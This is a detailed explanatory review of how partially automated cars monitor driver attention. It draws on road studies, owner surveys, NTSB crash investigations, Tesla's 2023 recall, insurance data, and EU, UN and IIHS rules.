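Camera monitoring should teach drivers to look up regularly, even if they only learn the camera's timing. A driver can nudge a steering wheel while looking at her phone, but she has to face the road to satisfy a camera. Camera-based systems are replacing those that rely on steering-wheel torque alone. Automotive Fleet reports that Autopilot has used a driver-facing camera since 2021, although the cars in the MIT study did not use theirs. Use of hands-free systems is also growing quickly. Kelley Blue Book's *Ford says hands-free driving is up 88%* (2026) reports that hands-free mileage with Ford's BlueCruise system rose by 88% in 2025.

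The largest road dataset comes from LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, in *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*. They analysed signals that 2,642 privately owned Cadillacs transmitted over 14 months from February 2020, including 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on. Drivers received at least one attention reminder in 47 percent of the periods when they used Super Cruise. (The paper's abstract gives 57 percent, but in the body that is the figure for steering overrides, so it appears to be a mistake.) Drivers resolved 91 percent of the reminders before the system escalated.

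These figures imply at least 83 reminders per 1,000 miles with Super Cruise, compared with about 320 in the Teslas. The true Super Cruise rate must be higher, possibly much higher, because some periods included several reminders. Lockouts were about equally common in the two groups, which both averaged roughly 900 miles of automated driving. Of the Cadillacs whose drivers had used Super Cruise, 32 percent had at least one lockout, compared with 4 of the 14 Tesla drivers (29 percent). Camera monitoring therefore did not make lockouts rare, but it is unclear how many resulted from inattention. Super Cruise can also lock out drivers who fail to take over when the mapped road ends or the system loses the lane markings, and only 24 percent of its takeover requests followed an attention reminder.

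LeBlanc and colleagues also examined braking in the five seconds after Super Cruise stopped steering. They compared it with braking on the same stretches of road without Super Cruise, allowing for the gentle slowing that tends to accompany any handover. Hard braking was not unusually common after takeover requests that followed an attention reminder. After requests with other causes, away from motorway exits, the odds of hard braking were about 2.2 times as high as in the comparison drives. Perhaps the drivers who had been looking away were seldom in danger at that moment. However, the data don't show whether the driver or the car braked, and there is no video to show what the drivers saw. General Motors, which makes Super Cruise, employed two of the researchers.

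The analysis combines each car's whole record, so it doesn't show whether drivers changed with experience. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) followed individual drivers for longer. Its 27 drivers, aged 21 to 75, covered 354,768 miles over 14 months with a partial automation system that was not yet on sale and gave escalating alerts when they stopped paying attention. They averaged about 13,000 miles each, 15 times as far as the average Tesla driver in the MIT study. They responded quickly and reliably to reminders and takeover alerts, and showed no sign of learning to ignore them.

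That result answers the common worry that drivers will eventually ignore reminders. The Tesla drivers didn't ignore them either. They put a hand back on the wheel just as promptly in week four as in week one, but they triggered more reminders and let go sooner afterwards. Drivers with camera monitoring could therefore have adapted in the same way while still responding promptly over 14 months. To find out whether cameras prevent this, researchers would need to know whether first-stage reminders became more frequent and how much drivers looked at the road between them. They could also give the same people a car with each kind of monitoring for a month, in random order. For now, the evidence best supports the view that cameras change what drivers must do to end a reminder, and that drivers keep doing it. It is uncertain whether they supervise better between reminders.

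Camera systems also send reminders to attentive drivers. In a service bulletin about Super Cruise switching off with the message "Looking Away Too Long", General Motors (2024) lists possible causes besides inattention, including sun shining into the camera, glare on the driver's face at dawn or dusk, and a steering column at the wrong height. A driver who gets this message every evening on the way home may reasonably conclude that it has little to do with her attention.

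### Surveys of owners

Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 Subaru owners, most of whom seem content to have a camera monitoring them. Eighty-seven percent said they had the system, DriverFocus, on for most or all of their drives. Seventy percent would want it again, and 64 percent of those who used it thought it made them safer drivers. This approval is notable because 97 percent of users had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days. These are owners' impressions, so they can't show whether the alerts made drivers look at the road more.

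Only 4 percent had switched the system off in their settings, mainly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them. Cox and colleagues point out that the drivers who receive the most alerts would probably benefit most. If so, much of the possible safety benefit could be lost even when only this small minority switches the system off.

Many owners complained of false alarms when changing lanes, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025). The system, DriverFocus, gives no alert while the indicator is on, so these drivers had probably looked to the side or over their shoulders without indicating. Looking over the shoulder before changing lanes is good visual sampling, whether or not the driver indicates, and an alert at that moment discourages it, though IIHS treats the complaints as a misunderstanding about what should trigger an alert. To reduce annoyance,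 IIHS suggests starting with a gentle vibration and adding a sound only if the signs of distraction continue or there is clear danger.

Another survey concerned cooperative steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's position in its lane without switching off the automation. Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation for the study that IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes. The Ford and Nissan systems in the survey allow cooperative steering, while those from General Motors and Tesla stop steering when the driver does. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do:

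| Scene | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Owners with cooperative steering 36% more likely | Little difference |
| Passing a trailer that is touching the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a trailer that has been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Most owners believed that their own system allowed cooperative steering, even when it didn't, so beliefs about the design probably don't explain the difference. Mueller suggests that people become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the automation each time. These companies' customers may also differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy driving or trust technology. Each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free operation is a less likely explanation.

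The percentages are relative, so they don't show how many people would behave differently. If half of the other owners would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, a 40 percent reduction means that 30 percent of owners with cooperative steering would do so. If only a tenth of the others would, the figure is 6 percent. The owners were also stating what they intended to do, and they had just watched the hazard on a screen. The survey therefore tested whether they would act on a danger in front of them, not whether they would have been looking or noticed it. Willingness to act still matters, because many of the drivers who crashed at Volvo's test track were watching the road but waited for the car to act.

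### Gaming the timer or learning the rule

The Tesla results could mean that drivers gamed the safeguard. They let go of the wheel more, did more things unrelated to driving, and used the first alert as a cue to make a token movement. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, attributes this to teaching people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel".

The same results can also support strict safeguards. Drivers adjusted within about a week to a rule that only the car enforced. Escalated alerts fell by nearly two-thirds, and even the driver with 12 lockouts seems to have learned to avoid them. If a rule about steering torque can change behaviour this quickly, a rule about looking at the road might too. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation could leave drivers less time for other activities, though they say this still needs testing.

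Both readings assume that drivers learned what the car measured. No group drove without reminders, so some of the increase in hands-off driving may have come from growing trust in Autopilot. But learning explains the fall in escalated alerts better than trust alone does, because a more trusting driver should ignore the car for longer.

Looking away from the road for shorter periods could be safer even if drivers spend the same total time looking away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure is visible for three seconds. Every five minutes, one driver looks away once for 20 seconds, and another looks away ten times for two seconds each. The first driver will miss the failure entirely if it begins in the first 17 seconds of her look away, a 17 in 300 chance, or nearly 6 percent. The second will always have her eyes on the road for at least one second of the failure. A safeguard that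 replaces long looks away with short ones would therefore prevent some failures from going completely unseen. Long looks are a realistic concern, since *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* reports that ten people who commuted in a Tesla for a week made longer single glances with Autopilot on.

But one second may not be enough to understand what is happening, particularly for a driver who expects the car to handle it. IIHS similarly says that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. The Tesla drivers also had to move the steering wheel, not look at the road, so the times they let go of the wheel may not match the times they looked away.

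Car makers already change reminders through software updates, so a manufacturer could test the two readings by randomly assigning owners to a shorter or longer limit and recording their gaze for several months. If drivers only time their glances to avoid reminders, those with the shorter limit should look away more often, and their total time looking away should hardly fall. If strict rules improve habits, the total should fall and stay lower for a while after everyone returns to the same limit.

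Even this would measure looking, not detection. None of these studies counted how many automation failures drivers noticed, but their recordings may contain some failures. Reagan and colleagues set aside about an hour of driving in which Pilot Assist was switched on but temporarily inactive, either because the driver had intervened or because of the system itself. Researchers could pick out the cases caused by the system and time how long drivers took to look up and steer. The instrument panel shows the change, so these failures are not completely silent, but they would still test detection in people who had lived with the reminders for weeks and were not expecting a test.

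## Crash investigations, recalls and insurance data

Recordings of everyday driving seldom contain a dangerous failure, but crash investigations start with one that nobody caught in time. Investigators can reconstruct where a driver was looking to within a fifth of a second, but they can't determine how many similar crashes a reminder prevented. A recall changes the monitoring in a whole fleet almost at once, so researchers can compare the fleet before and after, but few unchanged cars remain as a comparison group. Insurance data cover enough cars to compare those with and without a system, but usually don't record whether the system was on.

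### A Tesla that monitored the steering wheel

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered left out of its lane. It entered the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit, sped up to about 71 mph and hit a crash cushion that an earlier accident had wrecked. The 38-year-old driver died. The car neither warned him nor braked, so this was a silent failure.

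Autopilot used steering torque as a proxy for attention, so it recorded nothing about the driver's eyes. CollisionWeek (2020) reports that the car began to steer towards the triangle about 5.9 seconds before impact and detected no force from the driver's hands from then on. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that the car detected no force for 34.4 percent of the last stretch on Autopilot and gave two visual alerts and one audible alert during that stretch.

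The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found better evidence of the driver's inattention in his phone logs. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that a game was open in the foreground when the car crashed. Data use in the last 11.5 minutes was the highest in 12 hours and consistent with online play, although the logs could not show whether he was holding the phone.

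The reminders were far too slow for this kind of failure. When the car was following another vehicle above 45 mph on a divided highway, Autopilot gave its first alert, a silent flash on the instrument panel, after three minutes without steering force. If a driver touched the wheel only when that alert appeared, a six-second failure starting at a random moment would coincide with the start of an alert only about 3 percent of the time (6/180).

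The Board gave two main causes: Autopilot had steered into the triangle because of its limitations, and the driver had not responded, probably because of the game and overreliance on the automation. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing cause and called steering torque an "ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement". Tesla later made its hands-off warnings come sooner.

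### A Ford that monitored the driver's gaze

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera, which removes the most obvious weakness of steering torque. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes what this camera recorded in a crash in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

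Ford's system alerted drivers after they looked away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Neither escalated, so he apparently looked back at the road each time. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the road and the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

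The table shows the results of applying AttenD, the Swedish algorithm with a two-second attention budget, to the same glances, assuming that the budget was full five seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | AttenD budget at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 | Screen | 0.6 s |
| 3.6–3.2 | Road | 0.9 s |
| 3.2–1.6 | Screen | 0 s |
| 1.6–1.2 | Road | 0.3 s |
| 1.2–0.2 | Screen | 0 s |
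| 0.2–0.0 | Road | 0.1 s |

AttenD would have classified the driver as distracted 2.3 seconds before impact, which might still have been too late. The Board cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. A stricter rule would have helped more if it had kept the driver from returning to the screen after the earlier alerts.

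The driver's glances at the road lasted 0.4 seconds at most. People can recognise a hazard that quickly if they expect one, but the Board also cites a laboratory study in which hazards appeared in only 1 percent of scenes. After a brief view, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. Drivers on a nearly empty motorway at night also expect few hazards. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all", but later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

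The Board concluded that the driver had enough opportunity to avoid the Honda. The road was lit and straight, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. The Board attributed the crash to distraction that stemmed from overreliance, and listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing cause. It also found that Ford's resettable timer did not effectively prevent distraction, but it did not list the monitoring among the causes, although it had done so for the Mountain View crash.

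Another Mach-E crashed in Philadelphia eight days later, killing two people. Its camera recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, yet she did nothing about a stationary car ahead. A photograph from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone there, the system classified his gaze as on the windscreen.

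The driver had also been drinking, with an estimated blood alcohol level about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit, and was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. So she may have been looking at the phone, or at the road without recognising the danger, and the gaze record can't show which.

Even these unusually detailed records have gaps. One of the San Antonio car's recording modules saved nothing from the crash, and the equivalent module in the Philadelphia car saved only two seconds of data from before impact. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the Board's investigators. American manufacturers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but they can't report crashes they don't know about. The Board therefore considers NHTSA's crash database incomplete, which makes it a poor basis for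 comparing monitoring across manufacturers.

### Tesla's 2023 recall

A recall makes the changes that an investigation can only recommend. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that NHTSA had spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security. NHTSA quotes Tesla as saying in the filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's findings but agreed to add warnings.

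The remedy was a software update sent to the cars wirelessly. According to the filing, which Teslarati quotes, the changes depended on the car's hardware and included:

- more prominent visual alerts
- a simpler way to switch Autosteer, the automated steering, on and off
- extra checks when drivers switched it on, and when they used it away from motorways or approached traffic controls
- eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising.

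The driver's duties stayed much the same. Tesla had already told users of the Mountain View driver's car to watch the road, keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Under the 2023 filing, drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention to the road, and the update was meant to enforce this better. Tesla can change its requirements with any later update, so the 2023 wording isn't a reliable guide to the rules for a particular car in late 2026.

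Within months, on 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update was adequate. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Auto Dealer Today reports that Tesla had since released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and that NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

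There were also at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The update did not prevent every crash, but we can't tell whether crashes became rarer without knowing how many miles were driven on Autopilot before and after it. The roughly 1,000 earlier crashes can't serve as a baseline because they come from a different period and NHTSA may have counted them differently.

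NHTSA's own test is more informative, though narrow. With the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between updated and older cars in the timing of the first warnings. The update may still have improved monitoring when the camera could see the driver. But darkness and sunglasses often hide the eyes, and a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera.

It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion in its inquiry as of October 2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99 percent, as remedied by January 2026. That figure counts the cars that received the software and doesn't show whether their drivers supervise better, which the inquiry has to establish.

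Tesla could probably have used its own data to find out whether the update reduced crashes. Wireless updates don't reach every car on the same day. If Tesla had chosen the order at random, it could have compared crashes per Autopilot mile in the same weeks between cars with and without the update. Comparing drivers who opted in with those who did not would be much less convincing, because people who volunteer for stricter checks may already be more careful.

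### Claims and crash rates

Insurers can compare cars without waiting for a recall. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, analyses insurance claims. HLDI concluded in an early bulletin that ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, was preventing crashes, but this soon looked premature. The data covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for a year), too few for a statistically significant result (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2020).

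HLDI's later analysis found no extra benefit from partial automation. Automotive Fleet reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but that adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT did not reduce claims further. For BMWs and Minis, eDriving reports a 13 percent reduction with warning and braking, and a 25 percent reduction for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding BMW's partial automation did not reduce claims significantly further.

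These comparisons could easily mislead in either direction. Cars with partial automation usually have other safety features too, and the people who buy them may drive differently. Drivers also use the automation mostly on motorways, while claims come from every kind of road. Automotive Dive explains that HLDI could not separate motorway claims from the rest, so its data included slow crashes on residential streets, where the automation was probably off.

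IIHS added police crash reports, which do record the road. *Convenience or safety system?* used slow roads as a check. If ProPILOT itself prevented crashes, its benefit should be concentrated on motorways and similar limited-access roads, and nearly disappear where drivers seldom switch it on. The results for Nissan Rogues went the other way:

| Crash type | Compared with cars that had only | Limited-access roads | Speed limit of 35 mph or less |
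|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Automatic emergency braking | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | Lane departure prevention | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Something other than ProPILOT must explain most of the difference on slow roads. Better headlights are one candidate, because the cars with ProPILOT generally had them, and those cars' advantage in lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads rose to 43 percent in the dark. If differences between the cars and their drivers, apart from ProPILOT, reduced rear-end crashes by 43 percent on fast roads too, the equipped cars should have done better there than they did. But headlights and driver differences may matter more on some roads than on others, so this doesn't prove that ProPILOT caused crashes.

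The study found "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS (2024) quotes its president, David Harkey, comparing it to power windows and heated seats. However, data that show only whether a car has the system, and not when it is in use, could obscure a real effect. Suppose drivers use the automation for a fifth of their motorway miles, and it prevents a fifth of the crashes that would have happened in those miles. Total motorway crashes would then fall by only about 4 percent, and a study could easily miss a decrease or increase of that size.

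The analyses provide even less evidence about monitoring. They compared cars with and without partial automation, and each system had the monitoring its maker chose, so they can't separate the effect of reminders from that of the automation. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the results may not apply to newer hands-free systems with cameras.

### Blaming the driver

The Board doesn't assign legal blame in its reports, and American law bars their use as evidence in civil suits for damages. Still, the Board names the driver's failure to respond as the central cause of each Ford crash. Critics can object that this holds people responsible for a task they do badly, and the Board itself writes that decades of research have shown that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. At Volvo's test track, more than a quarter of drivers who got attention reminders hit an obstacle, although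 nearly all had their eyes on the road just beforehand.

Drivers may also not know which failures to expect. Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control ignored stationary vehicles because Ford was worried about it braking for road signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that it was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention this rule. At the San Antonio driver's speed, the car would therefore not slow for a stopped Honda unless its separate emergency braking detected the danger. Cars have also kept automation on with very little sign that the driver was supervising it. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

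Drivers could have caught these particular failures. In both Ford crashes, a driver ahead had just avoided the same stationary vehicle, although one of them then lost control and hit the barriers. The San Antonio driver needed one proper look at the road in 12 seconds. Playing a phone game is also a choice in a way that mind wandering isn't. Some evidence suggests that shorter looks away from the road help. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator, drivers who looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions, though they were driving by hand.

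This reply is stronger for some crashes than for others. In San Antonio, the driver who avoided the Honda was controlling her own speed in a car without cruise control. Her reaction shows that the Honda was visible, but not that a person supervising automation would reliably have reacted to it. The Board's view that the driver had enough time is less secure for the Philadelphia crash, because the car ahead may have hidden the obstacle until shortly before the crash, and the recording was too short to show when that car moved aside.

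Both sides can be right, because one is mostly about individual crashes and the other about outcomes across many drivers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 automation failures would lead to 500 crashes if drivers had no duty to supervise, and that duties and reminders prevent 200 of them. In each of the remaining 300, an investigator might correctly conclude that an attentive driver had time to act. Investigators would have no files on the 200 prevented crashes, so supervision would look useless from the files alone. But repeating the instruction to pay attention might still do little to prevent the other 300, since those drivers had already received it.

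The Board likewise considers directives and warnings to drivers of limited use, and wants better monitoring and systems designed to keep drivers engaged. It also wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, which could prevent some crashes even when the driver never looks up.

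## Laws and ratings that require cameras to monitor driver attention

The National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend better monitoring, but since 7 July 2026 European Union law has required nearly every new car sold there to have a system that warns a driver who looks down for too long. The requirement covers ordinary driving as well as automated driving, and most of the evidence for it comes from ordinary driving.

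### The European distraction rule

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made distraction warnings compulsory in cars, vans, buses and lorries. The requirement applied to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles two years later, so a model approved earlier could be sold without the system until July 2026. Small-series manufacturers are exempt. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2023) and its technical annexes set out the details.

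The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) divide the driver's surroundings into zones, measured from a standard eye position. The windscreen and windows count as acceptable places to look, along with a margin of 10 degrees around them. The warning zone is what remains below a plane that slopes down from the eyes at 30 degrees, and it includes the driver's lap. Anything more than 55 degrees to either side is normally outside the warning zone. The car must warn a driver who keeps looking into the zone:

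- after at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more
- after at most 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h.

Manufacturers may extend the 3.5 seconds to 5 in conditions they have declared difficult for the system. At 130 km/h, a car travels 126 metres in 3.5 seconds and 181 metres in 5.

Some common distractions fall outside the zone. A phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers, may be within 10 degrees of the windscreen. A high central touchscreen may also be outside the zone, which begins about 40 cm below eye level for a screen 70 cm in front of the driver's eyes. A driver who turns round to a child in the back seat also gets no warning under the basic rule.

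Drivers can also avoid a warning by looking up briefly. The manufacturer decides how long a glance out of the zone must last to reset the timer, subject to a minimum of 50 milliseconds. The rule therefore appears to permit a timer like the one in the San Antonio Ford, which reset after a 0.2-second glance at the road. With such a timer, a driver could read her phone for 3.4 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, looking down 94 percent of the time.

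The warning combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. It may intensify until the driver looks up, but the car doesn't have to slow down or lock the driver out of anything. Drivers can switch off either the warnings or the whole system, depending on which the manufacturer allows. Whatever they switch off comes back on the next time the car starts.

The rule specifies what the system must detect and lets the manufacturer choose the technology. It doesn't require a camera, but a system that has to tell whether the driver is looking at her lap or the windscreen will almost certainly use one. *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction* (Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Commission, found that most existing systems used cameras to track the eyes and head.

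The car must have the system whether or not it has any automation. But while partial automation is on, the distraction warning may switch itself off if the automation has "an appropriate driver monitoring system". The annexes don't define "appropriate", so how the driver is monitored during partial automation depends largely on the separate rules for automation.

### What a car has to do to pass

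To approve a car, testers make spot checks on a track or in a simulation. A test driver stares at points such as each knee, the glove box, the gear lever and the central display. The testers check each point once between 20 and 35 km/h and once between 50 and 65 km/h. The car must warn the driver within 6.5 seconds at the lower speeds and 4 seconds at the higher ones, limits that include an extra half-second for measurement error.

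If no warning comes, the testers may repeat the test twice, with the driver doing something different each time. The car fails only if it misses the same point three times. Suppose a system randomly misses 10 percent of long looks, and the testers use 14 points at two speeds. The chance of missing any one point three times is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, so the system would pass the whole test about 97 percent of the time. A system that misses 30 percent would still pass 46 percent of the time. Real errors are probably less random. A camera that can't detect a look at the glove box will tend to miss it every time, and the test would catch that.

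The spot checks are less likely to catch errors that affect particular drivers, because the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. Manufacturers must supply their own evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population. According to Laxton and colleagues, there was too little research on the validity and reliability of these systems to design an official test for a wide range of people. Euro NCAP's requirements for sunglasses, masks and beards are therefore stricter than the law's test.

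The testers also check only for missing warnings. Manufacturers must design their systems to minimise false alarms, but the rule sets no maximum rate and the spot checks don't measure how often false alarms occur. No one tests whether ordinary drivers look up when warned, or whether they notice a hazard when they do.

### Partial automation and UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers driver control assistance systems, its term for partial automation. It came into force on 22 September 2024. Many countries inside and outside Europe use UNECE's vehicle regulations, but the United States and China don't approve cars under them.

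It requires more of the car than the distraction rule does. The car must monitor both the driver's hands and where she is looking. If she stops supervising, the car prompts her to hold the wheel or look at the road. If she doesn't respond, the alerts become stronger, and the car eventually stops. If she repeatedly fails to respond, the car can also lock her out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Nudging the wheel while reading a phone, which drivers could get away with in older Teslas, should therefore not meet the requirement.

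Regulators are now relaxing the requirement to hold the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for road safety, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that a UN working party endorsed new standards in January 2026. These would let cars carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads. ETSC considers these changes risky.

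According to part of the meeting's record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, Norway's representative welcomed improvements to driver monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and manoeuvres initiated by the car would bring these systems too close to automated driving, where the driver doesn't have to supervise. The working party sent the draft to its parent body for a vote in June 2026. Another proposal, dated April 2026, would allow cars not to ask drivers to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

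Research on holding the wheel doesn't fully support either side. Holding it made little difference at Volvo's test track, where most drivers were watching the road, but seemed to help in the Delft simulator, where most were distracted. Super Cruise drivers with both hands off the wheel resumed steering 0.6 seconds later, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 22 metres. Hands-free driving therefore seems most dangerous when the driver isn't watching the road, which makes the quality of eye monitoring more important.

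Letting the car overtake without confirmation may also affect where drivers look. A driver who has to approve a lane change has a reason to check her mirror first, but she loses that reason if the car changes lanes on its own and nearly always does so safely. SEEV would predict fewer looks at the mirror, and a camera that only checks whether she is facing the road wouldn't detect the difference.

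### Ratings and rules elsewhere

Euro NCAP can't keep a car off the market, but manufacturers care about its scores. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2023), Britain's Department for Transport expected little difference between the cars on sale in Northern Ireland, where the EU rule applies, and those in the rest of the United Kingdom, where it doesn't. Building separate versions would be expensive, and Euro NCAP's points give manufacturers another reason to fit the system everywhere.

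The United States has no general federal requirement for cars to monitor driver attention. In 2021, Congress told the Department of Transportation to research driver monitoring as a way to reduce distraction and complacency with automation, but it deferred the decision on a rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates the safeguards in partial automation. Its criteria include monitoring of both eyes and hands, alerts that escalate quickly, a slowdown if the driver doesn't respond, and a lockout from the system afterwards. In the first round, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor and none good. The ratings assess system design, so they don't show whether better-rated systems have fewer crashes.

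In 2025, China published a draft compulsory standard for partial automation that includes driver monitoring. Guidelines from the same year address user training. Training could complement a camera by changing what drivers expect from the automation, but reading the manual probably wouldn't do this, since it hardly helped the drivers Roberts and Ebadi studied.

| Scheme | Applies to | What counts as inattention | If the driver doesn't respond |
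|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction rule (compulsory) | Driving at 20 km/h or more, unless automation with its own monitoring is on | Looking into the lower zone for 3.5 s, or 6 s at lower speeds | The warning may intensify |
| UN Regulation 171 (compulsory where adopted) | Partial automation | Eyes away from the driving task, or hands off the wheel where the rules require them on it | Stronger alerts, then a stop |
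| Euro NCAP 2026 (voluntary) | Ordinary and assisted driving | One look away of 3–4 s, or 10 s in total within 30 s | Further warning, then a slowdown or stop |
| IIHS safeguards (voluntary) | Partial automation | Eyes off the road or hands away from the wheel | Escalating alerts, slowdown, lockout |

In March 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a distraction-warning regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The EU's limits may therefore spread, since countries that use UN regulations can adopt the same approach without writing their own rules.

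### Where the estimate of lives saved comes from

Supporters of the General Safety Regulation often say that it will save about 25,000 lives by 2038. This number is for a whole package of measures, including emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. It can be traced to a forecast by Seidl, Khatry and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of Policy Options for the mandatory implementation of different sets*, which compared three packages for the Commission. The largest package would prevent 24,794 deaths between 2021 and 2037 across the 28 countries then in the EU, according to the study's table. (A chart in the same study gives 24,974, apparently because someone swapped two digits.)

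The distraction warning accounts for only a small part of this. For cars, the largest package adds advanced distraction recognition and reversing cameras to the next largest one. Together, these two measures prevent another 1,256 deaths over 17 years, or about 74 a year. The distraction warning's own share must be smaller, though the smaller package already includes a basic system for drowsiness and inattention, and the model attributes some of the possible benefit to that system.

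Even this number depends on Seidl and colleagues' assumption that advanced distraction recognition would prevent 16.7 percent of the relevant casualties, a figure in which they rated their confidence as low. They credit it to an earlier report, *In depth cost-effectiveness analysis of the identified measures and features* (Seidl, Hynd and colleagues, 2017). They used the same percentage for the basic and advanced systems, but applied it to a larger group of crashes for the advanced one. They had found no evidence that an advanced system was on the market yet, so nobody could have measured its effect on crashes.

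The number of relevant crashes is uncertain too. Police records often miss distraction, so the researchers used an expert panel's estimate to double the recorded deaths and quadruple the recorded injuries. Some correction is reasonable, but the resulting forecast is the product of two rough guesses.

The forecast covers crashes involving both short-term and long-lasting inattention, but the final rule deals only with long looks into the lower zone, so applying the 16.7 percent to all of those crashes probably overstates the rule's benefit. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, which could narrow this gap by covering areas such as repeated short looks, mental distraction and looking towards the back of the car.

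*Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies* (Seidl, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a later British forecast, estimates the effect of distraction warnings separately. It predicts that making them compulsory in Great Britain would prevent 908 deaths and serious injuries between 2025 and 2039, or about 60 a year, with benefits 3.2 times the costs. Compulsory speed assistance would prevent 5,505. The forecast counts only what a British law would add and assumes that many cars would have the warnings anyway because of the EU rule, so it can't be compared directly with the European figures.

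According to the Department for Transport, the Commission prepared impact assessments for the General Safety Regulation but not for the act that set the time limits. The department considered the overall effect of the warnings hard to establish. The warnings may still work, and even a small effect could justify the cost in a fleet of hundreds of millions of cars, especially when the camera has other uses. But the forecasts are calculated from an assumed effect, so citing them as evidence that the warnings prevent crashes would be circular.

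### Evidence from drivers who steer for themselves

To support the EU rule, the European Commission cites an estimate that road users' distraction causes 10 to 30 percent of crashes in Europe, and an American estimate from 2009 that driver distraction may contribute to 16 percent of fatal collisions. These figures are about ordinary driving, since partial automation was not yet on the market in 2009 and was still rare when the European estimate appeared in 2019.

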